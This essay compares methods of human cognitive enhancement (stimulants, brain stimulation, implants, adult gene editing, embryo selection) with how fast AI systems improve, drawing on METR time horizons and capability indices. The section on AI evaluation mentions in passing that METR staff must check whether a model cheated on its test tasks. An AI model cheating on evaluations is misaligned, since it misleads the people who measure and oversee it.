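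*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined trials in people who were not short of sleep. Methylphenidate improved performance by 0.21 SDs overall, and by a little over 0.4 SDs on tests of recall and sustained attention. Modafinil improved the updating of information held in memory by 0.28 SDs. A gain of 0.21 SDs would be about 3 points on an IQ test, but these trials mostly measured narrower abilities, and only while the drug was active. Some earlier estimates were far higher, such as the 1.4 SDs for methylphenidate cited in *Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review of enhancement methods.

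Other studies also suggest that the effects are small. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015) combined 48 studies of methylphenidate and amphetamine, with 1,409 participants, and found a small but statistically significant benefit. *Enhancement stimulants* reports a placebo-controlled trial that found no effect of Adderall, a mixture of amphetamine salts, on any of its measures of executive function, memory or creativity. The trial was large enough to detect a medium effect but could have missed a small one, so the two results are compatible.

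Memory and attention tests are also much easier than research. *Not so smart?* (Bowman, Coghill and colleagues, 2023) used a harder task, in which people choose from items of different weights and values to fit the most value into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. Forty adults aged 18 to 35 worked through eight of these problems in each of four sessions, at least a week apart. Before each session they took a single dose of methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo, without knowing which.

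The drugs made people work harder but less effectively. On methylphenidate, participants took around 50% longer, according to Good Morning America, and spent almost as long on the easiest problems as on the hardest ones with the placebo. They also moved more items in and out of the knapsack. Yet they were no more likely to find the best solution, and the average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. On all three drugs, each move achieved less, and people's first full knapsacks shared fewer items with the best one. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs increased motivation but made people's search for a solution more random.

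People who had been above average on the placebo tended to fall below average on a drug, and vice versa. The correlation between someone's productivity on the placebo and on methylphenidate was −0.43. Random measurement error would bring strong and weak performers closer together, but it wouldn't normally reverse their order. Still, the trial involved 40 people, one kind of problem and single doses at the high end of the usual range, so other researchers should repeat it. If the reversal is real, these drugs could make the most productive researchers worse at their work.

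Better drugs may exist, but companies have little reason to look for them. Bostrom and Roache (2009), in *Smart Policy*, note that regulators license drugs to treat disease, so a pill that only helps healthy people would struggle to get approved. At the time, every licensed drug with a possible enhancing effect had begun as a treatment for some illness. Academics also struggled to get funding to study enhancement. An effective enhancer would need a new biological target, long safety trials in healthy people and probably a change in licensing rules. After that it could spread quickly, since taking a pill is far easier than having brain surgery. Bostrom has argued that even a 1% gain would be valuable if scientists everywhere received it.

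### Schooling, nutrition and brain stimulation

Education has a better record than any drug. An extra year of school raises IQ scores by a few points, though it is less clear how long the gain lasts and how far it extends beyond the tests. But new researchers typically already have about 20 years of education, and one more year would delay their work. Specialised training can produce much larger gains within a narrow area. Bostrom and Roache cite memory techniques that improve performance on particular memorisation tasks by more than 1,000%, but such skills usually don't carry over to other problems.

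Correcting iodine deficiency and removing lead from water and paint mostly protect the brain before birth and in childhood, so, as with genetic enhancement, the benefits come only once those children grow up. A country can also make each correction only once. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) supports eliminating lead poisoning but doesn't expect it to raise humanity's maximum intelligence much. It would still raise aggregate ability, because a gain of a few IQ points per person adds up to a lot across a population.

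Adults who already eat well can still sleep better and exercise more. *Pills or Push-Ups?* compares caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil with sleep, exercise and computer-based training, and concludes that the drugs are no more effective. That finding is useful for someone who sleeps badly, but a well-rested scientist has little left to gain.

Brain stimulation is meant to improve particular functions directly. Transcranial direct current stimulation, the most accessible form, uses electrodes on the head to pass a weak current through the brain, making the tissue beneath more excitable. Results suggest that it involves trade-offs. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area helped people learn numerical material but made them less automatic at using it. Stimulating another area had the opposite effect.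 A student might accept slower learning for greater fluency, but neither result shows a rise in general ability. Showing that would require benefits that appear across many kinds of problem and last after the current stops. The available devices also affect large regions of the brain, which makes it hard to target whatever limits a person's reasoning.

### Brain implants

A brain–computer interface uses electrodes to read signals from neurons, and some can also send signals back. Current implants are for patients. Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, reported in 2024 that its first patient, a paralysed man, controlled a cursor at 8 bits per second. That is a great benefit to someone who can't use his hands, but it was a little slower than the company's engineers managed with a mouse. The trials that Neuralink and its competitors ran in 2025 and 2026 aimed to restore lost abilities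 such as movement and speech, not to make healthy people more intelligent.

A faster connection to a computer would not necessarily help a healthy person think because, as Bostrom points out, the senses already supply the brain well. The eye alone sends it nearly 10 million bits per second, and a great deal of specialised tissue interprets them. He also argues that people cannot simply download knowledge, because every brain develops its own way of representing ideas, which a computer would have to learn. A healthy user can therefore get most of what an implant could offer from a screen, and more safely.

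The best reply is that communication within the brain may be the limit, and an implant could improve it. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* proposes connecting distant brain areas through electrodes and wires, with no computer doing the thinking. About half the volume of the human brain is white matter, the insulated fibres that carry signals over long distances, compared with about a tenth in rodents. These fibres take up space and use energy, so evolution would probably not have favoured so many of them unless long-range communication was very useful. Wires also carry signals faster than nerve fibres do. Neurons would interpret the signals, so engineers would not need to understand how the brain encodes information.

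This reply answers Bostrom's argument about data from outside, but it leaves open whether an adult brain could use the new connections. The fibres that evolution added develop along with the rest of the brain, whereas wires would join areas that have already developed without them. Synapses also carry signals in both directions, and electrodes would not reproduce that feedback.

The engineering is a long way off too. Benson-Tilsen estimates that current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections and that a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million. He expects each tenfold increase to take several years of research. If each took three to five years, a hundredfold increase would take six to ten. Surgeons couldn't safely insert a hundred times as many of today's electrodes, because these kill more neurons than they record from.

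Connecting two people's brains might need far fewer electrodes, perhaps about a hundredth as many. The pair could exchange information faster than by talking, but Benson-Tilsen isn't sure they would be much better at hard conceptual problems. Another proposal is to grow more than 100 million neurons in a laboratory and transplant them. There is some evidence that human brain tissue can integrate into rodent brains, and surgeons have tried smaller transplants as treatments for brain damage. But biologists do not yet know how to grow high-quality neurons, and the added cells would help little if the real limit was long-range communication.

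### Editing genes in the adult brain

In *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023), the pseudonymous bloggers GeneSmith and Kman propose changing the gene variants linked to intelligence in the brain cells of living adults. They would use base editors and prime editors, newer forms of CRISPR that cause fewer errors because they don't cut both strands of the DNA. The plan requires choosing the variants, getting an editor into most of the brain's roughly 200 billion cells, and making hundreds or thousands of changes in each. It also assumes that those changes still affect intelligence in an adult.

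They favour delivering the editor with lipid nanoparticles, tiny bubbles of fat like those in the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. The particles would travel through the bloodstream carrying instructions for making the editor, and each cell that absorbed one would build the editor itself. Most such particles end up in the liver, and the blood–brain barrier keeps out most of the rest. Researchers have got a chemotherapy drug across the barrier by coating nanoparticles with a molecule that brain blood vessels recognise, but they were targeting glial cells, the brain's support cells, and neurons might need a different method. Viruses enter cells more easily, but the immune system learns to attack them, which makes repeat doses difficult.

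The most edits GeneSmith and Kman found in one cell was 31, not counting changes to many copies of the same gene, and that was in a laboratory cell line that is unusually easy to edit. They suggest making perhaps 100 edits per dose, so the 2,500 edits in their most ambitious projections would take 25 doses. Different cells would also receive different sets of edits. Neurons tolerate some variety, since the average one has about 1,500 random mutations by age 45, but deliberate edits are more likely to fall in important parts of the genome.

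Whether the variants still have an effect in adults depends on when the relevant genes are active. The gene DCX, which works in immature neurons, is most active in the second trimester of pregnancy and about 80 times less active by age 27, so editing it in an adult should do very little. But groups of genes involved in synapses and in the insulation of nerve fibres stay active throughout adulthood, and about 84% of all genes are active somewhere in the adult brain. Editing could therefore change how adult brain cells work, but it could not undo differences in how the brain developed.

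GeneSmith and Kman guess that half the intended edits would succeed in an average brain cell, and that a variant would have half as much effect in an adult as in an embryo. Allowing for some smaller losses, an adult would get about 21% of the benefit of perfect edits in an embryo. With the genetic data available in 2023, perfect embryo edits would add about 30 IQ points, so an adult would gain about 6.

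They think the gain could exceed 100 points if researchers had DNA and test scores from 3 million people instead of 135,000, and could make 2,500 edits. That figure is probably much too high. They assume that common variants explain 25% of the variance in intelligence, but Gusev puts the ceiling within families at 14%. Using his figure would shrink the effects by about a quarter. They also assume that half the effect survives into adulthood, which matters even more because nobody has measured it. If only a tenth survived, 100 points would become 20. Benson-Tilsen puts the optimistic ceiling at 2 or 3 SDs (30 to 45 points).

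The proposal starts with tests in cell cultures and mice. GeneSmith and Kman would then edit adult cows, because good polygenic scores exist for traits such as milk production, and a change in milk yield would show whether editing many variants works in a grown animal. Chimpanzees would follow, then people with a serious brain disease such as Alzheimer's, and finally healthy volunteers. GeneSmith gave the project a 10% chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by about the end of 2028. Delivery was still an open problem in 2026. In *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026), which describes a \$2–4 million grant round, Benson-Tilsen asks to hear from anyone with a good way to speed up work on delivery. He also doubts that adult editing could have large effects.

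### Brain emulation and AI tools

Whole brain emulation would scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. The simulated person could think faster, copy themselves and try out changes to their own mind. Emulation would avoid the limits of the skull, but it is the most distant of the adult routes. Benson-Tilsen says scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in under a second, but know much less about processes that take more than five seconds, which thinking also depends on. Full tests would be extremely expensive, and researchers would have no obvious way to check whether a partial simulation was correct. He expects emulation to take longer than genetic enhancement of children. Partial success could also be a major advance in AI, so an emulation project might bring forward the takeoff its supporters wanted to prepare for.

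Bostrom and Roache wrote in 2009 that the largest gains in people's mental abilities had come from computers, software and the internet. AI assistants, which are already available, continue that trend. A researcher with a good AI assistant can do things that neither a drug nor a brain stimulator would make possible. But the gain depends on how good the AI model is, and a better model needs less help from the person using it. AI tools can therefore make researchers more productive before takeoff, but they can't give people a head start on AI.

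### Could adult methods take decades too?

Benson-Tilsen favours genetic changes before birth, even though the children would need years to grow up. In *FAQ* (2026), an essay on whether AI will arrive before such methods can help, he agrees that a fast method for adults would be better, but argues that nobody has one and that developing one could easily take decades.

His first reason is the lack of data. Researchers can study genetic variants in people who already carry them, but they can't do this for a new implant or brain treatment. A researcher who treats one volunteer and waits a year has one data point, and even that may be misleading, because people improve at intelligence tests with practice.

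The experiments would also be slow. An enhanced adult might need months or years to develop new ways of thinking, so a successful treatment could look like a failure at first. Preparing each new version of the treatment might take just as long. Scientists can check a treatment's safety in animals, but they have no good measure of animal intelligence that carries over to people. By contrast, they can use animals to test most of the stem-cell work behind genetic enhancement.

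Adult brains are also harder to change. They have lost many of the connections they had in childhood, and some of their structures have become fixed. During development, the body can compensate for small disturbances and still build a working brain, but this process has ended by adulthood. The skull and the blood–brain barrier make large-scale treatment harder still. Benson-Tilsen also expects adult methods to get less funding, because parents' wish for healthy children will drive genetic technology forward, whereas most brain treatments serve small groups of patients. With little funding, researchers would have to run their experiments one after another.

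The argument is strong against anyone who expects adult enhancement to produce a large gain soon. Nothing in the drug or stimulation trials suggests a way to add even 1 SD of general ability, and nobody knows how many rounds of experiments it would take to find one. The argument is weaker as a reason to think genetic enhancement will be quicker. Benson-Tilsen says that genetic methods probably don't need a full test in people, because existing people supply the evidence. That is reasonable for a modest gain, but much less so for the 7 SDs he is aiming for. Checking a prediction that far above the average would mean waiting 20 years for the children to grow up. In that time, researchers could run ten successive two-year experiments on adults.

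His other points don't apply equally to every adult method. Gene editing can use the same genetic data as embryo selection, but it mostly lacks a measure of how much each variant still affects an adult. Studies in cows could provide part of the answer without measuring the animals' intelligence. Companies that want to treat Huntington's disease already have a reason to work out how to deliver gene editors to the brain, although they need to change only one gene, not hundreds. Small gains from a drug are also quick to test. Bowman and colleagues needed only four sessions per person to find that three popular stimulants didn't help with a hard problem.

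Benson-Tilsen says he could easily be wrong, and would probably switch to adult enhancement if someone launched an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which could run many experiments at once. No such effort exists. A better drug could bring a modest improvement at any time, but there is no credible date for a large gain in adults. Genetic enhancement has a clearer technical path, and its delays are easier to estimate.

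## From the first enhanced births to an effect on research

Even a germline method that worked perfectly would not help research during the maturation lag, the 20 years or more between an enhanced child's birth and that person's first contribution. Enhanced people would then replace existing researchers, which is a slower process. The total time depends on how old scientists are when they do important work and on how many parents use the method.

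### The age of discovery

*Age and Great Invention* (Jones 2008) collected the ages at which Nobel Prize winners did their prize-winning research and at which inventors made the major advances listed in histories of technology. People made 42% of these achievements in their thirties and 30% in their forties. They made only 7% by the age of 26, and none before 19. The average age at achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

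Part of the rise could simply reflect an older population, since a country with more scientists in their fifties will get more discoveries from people in their fifties. To separate the two effects, Jones modelled the average potential for great work at age $a$ as a product:

$$\bar{x}_a = L_1(a) \times L_2(a)$$

$L_1$ is the share of people who have finished their training by that age, and $L_2$ is how productive a trained person of that age is. He fitted the model to American innovators, using census data on the population's ages. The aging of the population accounted for about 40% of the trend, and later career starts accounted for nearly all the rest. Great innovators began their active careers at an average age of 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000. Their peak age rose from about 30 to nearly 40, and they did not make up for the lost years by becoming more productive later in life.

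Jones thinks the starting age has risen because each generation has more to learn before it can add anything. Scientists whose training was interrupted by the two world wars had to make it up afterwards, which provides some support for this explanation. If the starting age kept rising at the same rate, it would reach 35 by 2050, about when children born in the mid-2020s would be entering research. That is only an extrapolation, and better ways of learning could reverse the trend.

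Other studies of Nobel laureates also find few very young discoverers today. *Scientific productivity increases with age* (Kellogg School of Management, 2011) reports that about 20% of laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine before 1905 did their prize-winning work before age 30, and that by 2000 almost none did. By 2000, only 19% of great achievements in physics were made by age 40, according to *Breakthrough scientific discoveries no longer dominated by the very young* (Grabmeier, 2011). In *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates*, the average age of laureates at the time of their prize-winning papers is 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine.

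Scientists tend to do their major work younger in some fields than in others. Jones and Weinberg (2011), in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity*, found that the typical age for such work varies more over time than between fields, and that it follows changes in training and in the amount of theoretical work. The shifts were especially large in physics and coincided with the emergence of quantum mechanics. *Creative Careers*, a study of Nobel laureates in economics, found that many of them peaked well before 30. Enhanced people might therefore do major work in their twenties if they chose a new or highly theoretical field, where there is less to learn first.

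Enhanced people might still have to wait for control over their own research. American researchers with PhDs received their first grant from the National Institutes of Health at an average age of 34.3 in 1970 and 41.7 in 2004, according to *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns*. A funder that wanted results sooner could shorten this wait much more easily than it could shorten childhood.

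### How much earlier very able people contribute

Enhanced children might learn faster than the scientists in these studies did. The closest evidence comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed several thousand Americans who scored very high on the SAT, a college entrance exam, by age 13. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001), in *Top 1 in 10,000*, tracked 320 of the ablest for ten years. The participants pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the normal rate, and several had produced notable scientific, technical or literary work by their early twenties.

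They were also promoted quickly. *Tracking Exceptional Human Capital Over Two Decades* (Lubinski, Benbow and colleagues, 2006) compared people from this group, at an average age of 33.6, with former students of leading American doctoral programmes in science, engineering and mathematics, who were almost two years older. Among those with tenure-track jobs at the top 50 universities, 21.7% of the precocious group were already full professors, against 6.5% of the former doctoral students.

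Their first papers did not come especially early, though. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2012), in *When Less Is More*, matched 363 precocious children who had skipped at least one school grade with 657 similar children who had not, separately within three cohorts: roughly the top 1%, 0.5% and 0.01% for their age. Among those in the first cohort who went on to publish in science or engineering, the median age at first paper was 25.2 for grade skippers and 28 for the others. The gap was 1.7 years in the second cohort and only 0.3 years in the third.

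The gap shrank because the children who had not skipped a grade published earlier in each successive cohort. The grade skippers' median age at first publication stayed at about 25 in all three, even though the last cohort was far more selective than the first. This suggests that, beyond a certain point, the age at which people publish their first paper depends more on the length of training than on ability. The comparison is imperfect because it includes only people who published, and children who skip grades may be unusually ambitious in ways the matching didn't account for. An education designed for enhanced children could also be faster than the education these participants had. A reasonable central estimate for the maturation lag is therefore 25 years, with the early twenties possible for a few.

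The table follows a child born in 2030.

| Milestone | Age | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest notable work by a few exceptional people | Early twenties | 2051–2054 |
| Typical first paper among very able people who publish | 25 | 2055 |
| Start of active careers among great innovators in 2000 | 31 | 2061 |
| Average age of Nobel-winning work | 38–42 | 2068–2072 |

Replacing the workforce takes longer still. If researchers work from age 25 to 65, with equal numbers at every age, 2.5% of them are new each year. Even if all parents used the method from 2030, enhanced people would make up only a quarter of researchers in 2065 and half in 2075.

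### Why adoption would be gradual

Few parents would use the method at first, as Carl Shulman pointed out in a comment on *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence*, a blog post about whether humans could use gene editing to improve themselves in a rapid cycle before AI did the same. He agreed with another commenter that children take too long to mature for this to happen. He then gave several reasons why the effects of any reproductive technology would also be spread over decades.

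The births in any year are very few compared with the existing workforce of billions, which already includes many people of extraordinary ability. Most births are also either unplanned or to parents without access to IVF. Shulman put IVF at a few percent of births in rich countries and its more advanced versions at even less. Parents are cautious about new reproductive technologies, and a radical enhancement would carry a serious risk of unexpected side effects, which would put off even more of them.

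Public opinion might change faster than this suggests. Bostrom's slides *Genetic Interventions* compare American surveys from before and after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in 1978. In 1969, 18% said they would use IVF if they were infertile, and by the end of 1978, 53% did. In a 2004 survey, 68% approved of embryo selection to avoid a fatal childhood disease, but only 28% approved of it for strength or intelligence. A more recent national survey in *Science* found that more than 40% would favour testing embryos for IQ, according to BioEdge (2025). The researchers cited the history of IVF as a reason to expect attitudes to change rapidly.

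However, approval of a technology is a poor predictor of its use. Most Americans accepted IVF almost as soon as it existed, yet nearly half a century later it accounts for only a few percent of births. This is partly because most couples don't need it. A large gain in intelligence would give fertile couples a reason to want IVF, but they would still have to go through an expensive and unpleasant procedure, and most probably wouldn't bother for the 2.5 to 7 points available today. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for existing methods. A cheap way to make eggs from skin cells would remove some of the burden, but couples would still have to trust the method.

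### One year's births

A worked example shows how much one year of selection could add. Assume 3.6 million births, roughly the annual number in the United States, with parents using selection for 1% of them, or 36,000. Assume also that selection raises these children's average IQ from 100 to 107 without changing the spread. These figures are illustrative, and 7 points is at the top of the range for current methods.

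Without selection, 0.135% of children would have an IQ above 145, or 4,860 of the 3.6 million. For the selected children, 145 is 38 points above their average instead of 45, or 2.53 SDs instead of 3. About 0.57% of them have an IQ above 145, so the selected group contains about 204 such children instead of 49. The country gains 155 people above 145, an increase of 3%.

A 7-point shift has little effect on a typical child but more than quadruples the chance of exceeding 145. The reason is the shape of the bell curve, which falls more and more steeply away from the average. If selection moves the average up by $d$ SDs, the number of people at a point $z$ SDs above the old average changes by a factor of

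$$e^{zd - d^2/2}$$

This factor grows exponentially with $z$. The next table gives the effect on the share of selected children above various thresholds.

| IQ above | Without selection | With a 7-point gain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 68% | 1.4 times |
| 115 | 15.9% | 29.7% | 1.9 times |
| 130 | 2.3% | 6.3% | 2.8 times |
| 145 | 0.135% | 0.57% | 4.2 times |
| 160 | 0.0032% | 0.021% | 6.5 times |

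The large multiples apply only to the children whose parents used selection. The proportional increase for the whole country is the share of births involved times one less than the multiple, or 1% × 3.2 = 3.2%. At the higher threshold of 160, selection raises these children's chances more than sixfold but adds only about six people to the 114 the country would have had anyway.

Wider use raises the number of selected children with an IQ above 145 in direct proportion, but a larger average gain raises it much faster. If the average gain is 30 points, the lower end of the estimates for iterated embryo selection, 145 is only 1 SD above the selected children's average, and 16% of them exceed it.

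| Share of births | Extra people above 145 with a 7-point gain | With a 30-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 155 (up 3%) | 5,660 (up 117%) |
| 10% | 1,550 (up 32%) | 56,600 (up 1,165%) |

The number of extra people rises more than 36-fold when the gain is about four times as large, but only tenfold when there are ten times as many users. The 10% row is also well above present use, since all IVF accounts for only a few percent of births.

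The result for the smaller gain is quite sensitive to the assumptions. With a gain of 3 points, close to what Karavani and colleagues got in their simulation, the extra people number about 43. Selection would also narrow the spread a little, because it removes low-scoring embryos. If the 7 points came from choosing among ten embryos, the SD would fall from 15 to about 14.5, and the 155 would become roughly 110. On the other hand, the parents who used selection first might be more able than average. If their children would have averaged 110 anyway, the same 7 points would add about 760 people above 145, an increase of 16%. (This keeps the SD at 15.)

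Many of the extra people would not become researchers. Medical Xpress (2016) described a second group of 259 precocious students, all in the top 0.01% for their age. By age 40, 37% had earned doctorates, 9% held a patent and 7.5% were tenured professors. If 7.5% of the 155 extra people also became tenured professors, each year's births would produce about 12 more of them. That estimate is probably too high, because someone with an IQ just above 145 is less exceptional than those students were.

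The effect on the whole workforce would also take decades to build up. If 1% of parents used selection every year, a country would have 1,550 extra people with IQs above 145 ten years after the first selected children turned 25. Without selection, it would have about 194,000 such people between the ages of 25 and 65 at the same birth rate, so the increase would be 0.8%. It would take another 30 years to reach 3%. This is consistent with Shulman and Bostrom's view that the effects over 50 years would probably not be drastic.

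### Repeated improvement and the single leap

The maturation lag also sets the pace of the human version of Good's intelligence explosion. *Fast Takeoff in Biological Intelligence* puts the length of each round of improvement at a minimum of 12 years, and usually much longer. One commenter objected, correctly, that the people who invent the next improvement need not be the parents of the children who receive it, but this doesn't shorten the round, because the inventors still have to grow up. Another possibility raised in the discussion is that higher intelligence requires a longer childhood, though nobody knows whether it does.

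With a maturation lag of 25 years, three rounds take 75 years. If each round added 15 points to everyone's IQ, the average would rise by 6 points a decade, only twice the rate of the Flynn effect. In Bostrom's terms, this could only be a slow takeoff. Iterated embryo selection doesn't avoid the problem, although it fits many genetic generations into a few years. No enhanced people grow up between rounds to do research, so every round depends on what today's scientists already know about the genetics of intelligence.

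The best reply is that one round might be enough. A commenter on the post allowed for "a single great leap" if scientists learned to make dramatically smarter people all at once, without trial and error. tsvibt's aim of creating many people 7 SDs above the mean would be such a leap. It would require waiting only once for children to mature, and it would also weaken Shulman's point about the small number of births. If the average gain were 45 points, half the children would exceed 145, so fewer than 10,000 births would produce as many such people as the United States now does in a year. A determined government or a few thousand wealthy families could manage that even if most parents never adopted the method. How much those people would add to research depends on whether exceptional individuals matter more than numbers, which a later section discusses.

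Proceeding "without trial and error" would be difficult because larger gains carry more risk of harm, which would give doctors and parents more reason to wait for evidence from the first children. If they waited until those children were ten and could take a reliable intelligence test, the main group would be born about 11 years after the first group and would typically publish its first papers about 36 years after the first group's birth. A project could skip the wait, but it would expose thousands of children to an untested change. A few successful early children might contribute sooner, but they would probably be too few to transform a field unless their abilities were far beyond anything on record.

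Even if genetic enhancement produced a leap in intelligence, a second round might not follow. Several commenters expected enhanced people to work on AI instead, because once the easy genetic gains were gone, new ideas about intelligence would be easier to implement in software than in a genome. Enhanced people could also test those ideas without waiting for another generation to grow up.

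## How fast AI systems improve and come into use

AI systems go through the same stages as human cognitive enhancements, from invention to spread, but most of the stages last weeks or months instead of years. The length of these stages determines how soon a good idea becomes a better research tool, and so how quickly AI could speed up its own development.

### From a new idea to working copies

There is no typical time it takes to invent something, but a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun gives some sense of the work involved. Volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* gives an estimate of 16 hours' work for each 1% gain in speed, with most of that time spent on ideas that failed.

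Production means training a model with the new methods. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That is a new model every month or two. Training runs can overlap, so a single run may take longer than that.

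Public releases used to be much further apart. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later, and GPT-6 Astra 13 months after that. GPT-6.2 Astra followed less than three months later, on 18 November 2026, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). These gaps are only a rough guide to the pace of progress, because companies choose their own version numbers and OpenAI released other important models in between.

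Testing a new model is fairly quick. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, usually needs at least one or two weeks to run a model through its main set of tasks. In theory the roughly 1,000 runs could finish in a day, but equipment breaks down and people have to check whether the model cheated. A new model can also affect AI research months before its public release, because the company that made it can use it internally. In early November, Anthropic still had not released the model it finished training in July, but its staff were already working with unreleased models.

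A company with enough chips can copy a finished model almost immediately, but people still have to learn how to use it. This took a few months at OpenAI, where researchers give much of their work to agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. Infobae reports that agents' working time rose elevenfold between May and October 2026, to 5.7 working days per researcher for every calendar day. At their busiest, two thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once.

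The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came into wide use in less than a year. OpenAI released its first, o1, in December 2024. By October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, described reasoning models as unremarkable tools that millions of people used every day. They added that people need time to fit AI into their work.

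Widely used AI tools do not always make people faster, though. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier METR trial in which experienced programmers took 20% longer to complete tasks when they used AI tools from early 2025. A second trial with newer tools gave unreliable results because many programmers would not take part if it meant working without AI. Those who gain most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial probably understates the benefit.

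Customers are buying more AI services. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Revenue is a rough measure of use, since it also depends on prices. Later models should spread faster than the first ones did, because firms that have already reorganised their work around one model can often switch to the next with little effort.

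### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. It is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its hundred or more tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on every task six times and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

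A time horizon therefore measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A 50% success rate can also hide a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

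Horizons have grown very quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly because they cover different periods. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and a possible acceleration from 2024. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's later results, gives a doubling time of 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* gives about 3.5 months for the newest models, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

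The choice shifts long extrapolations by more than a year and a half. The next table starts from a 50% horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and shows when it would reach a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | One working month | One working year |
|---|---|---|
| 188 days | January 2028 | November 2029 |
| 129 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 3.5 months | March 2027 | April 2028 |

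The starting point is also very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a difference of 16 months of growth at the middle rate.

To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails, but the newest models can do most of the tasks it has. METR calls any time horizon above 16 hours unreliable. The last model it had added by September 2026 was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, in May, and that model had already reached the 16-hour mark. Time horizons therefore give strong evidence of fast growth up to early 2026 but very little evidence about what happened after that.

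Critics also object to what the test measures. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argues that a 50% success rate is a low standard and that the results don't show whether AI can work reliably. In METR's first results for Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon fell from 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success to 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. If so, Marcus's objection lowers the estimate of what AI can do today but has little effect on the estimated speed of improvement.

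Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for basing its human completion times on a small, unrepresentative group of people and for using artificial tasks. A computer scores every task, the agent doesn't have to deal with other people, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. METR accepts much of this. It says its contractors know less about each task than someone who does the same work every day, so they take longer, and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Both problems make METR's time horizons too long as estimates of what AI can do in a real job.

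### Is progress speeding up?

Capability indices avoid some of these problems by combining many tests into one score. The most widely used is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

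Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* equates about five points on the index with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, almost exactly the 129-day figure. This is a useful but only partial check on the trend, because this conversion rule comes from the same models that METR tested.

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of AI ability and checked which curve best predicted data it had held back. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. There is less agreement about whether progress sped up again in late 2025 and 2026 and, if so, whether AI itself caused it.

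The main evidence comes from METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR studied the company's test scores, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3, allowing for other uncertainties.

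Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. That drop supports Naam's view that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) lists two more of METR's reservations: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

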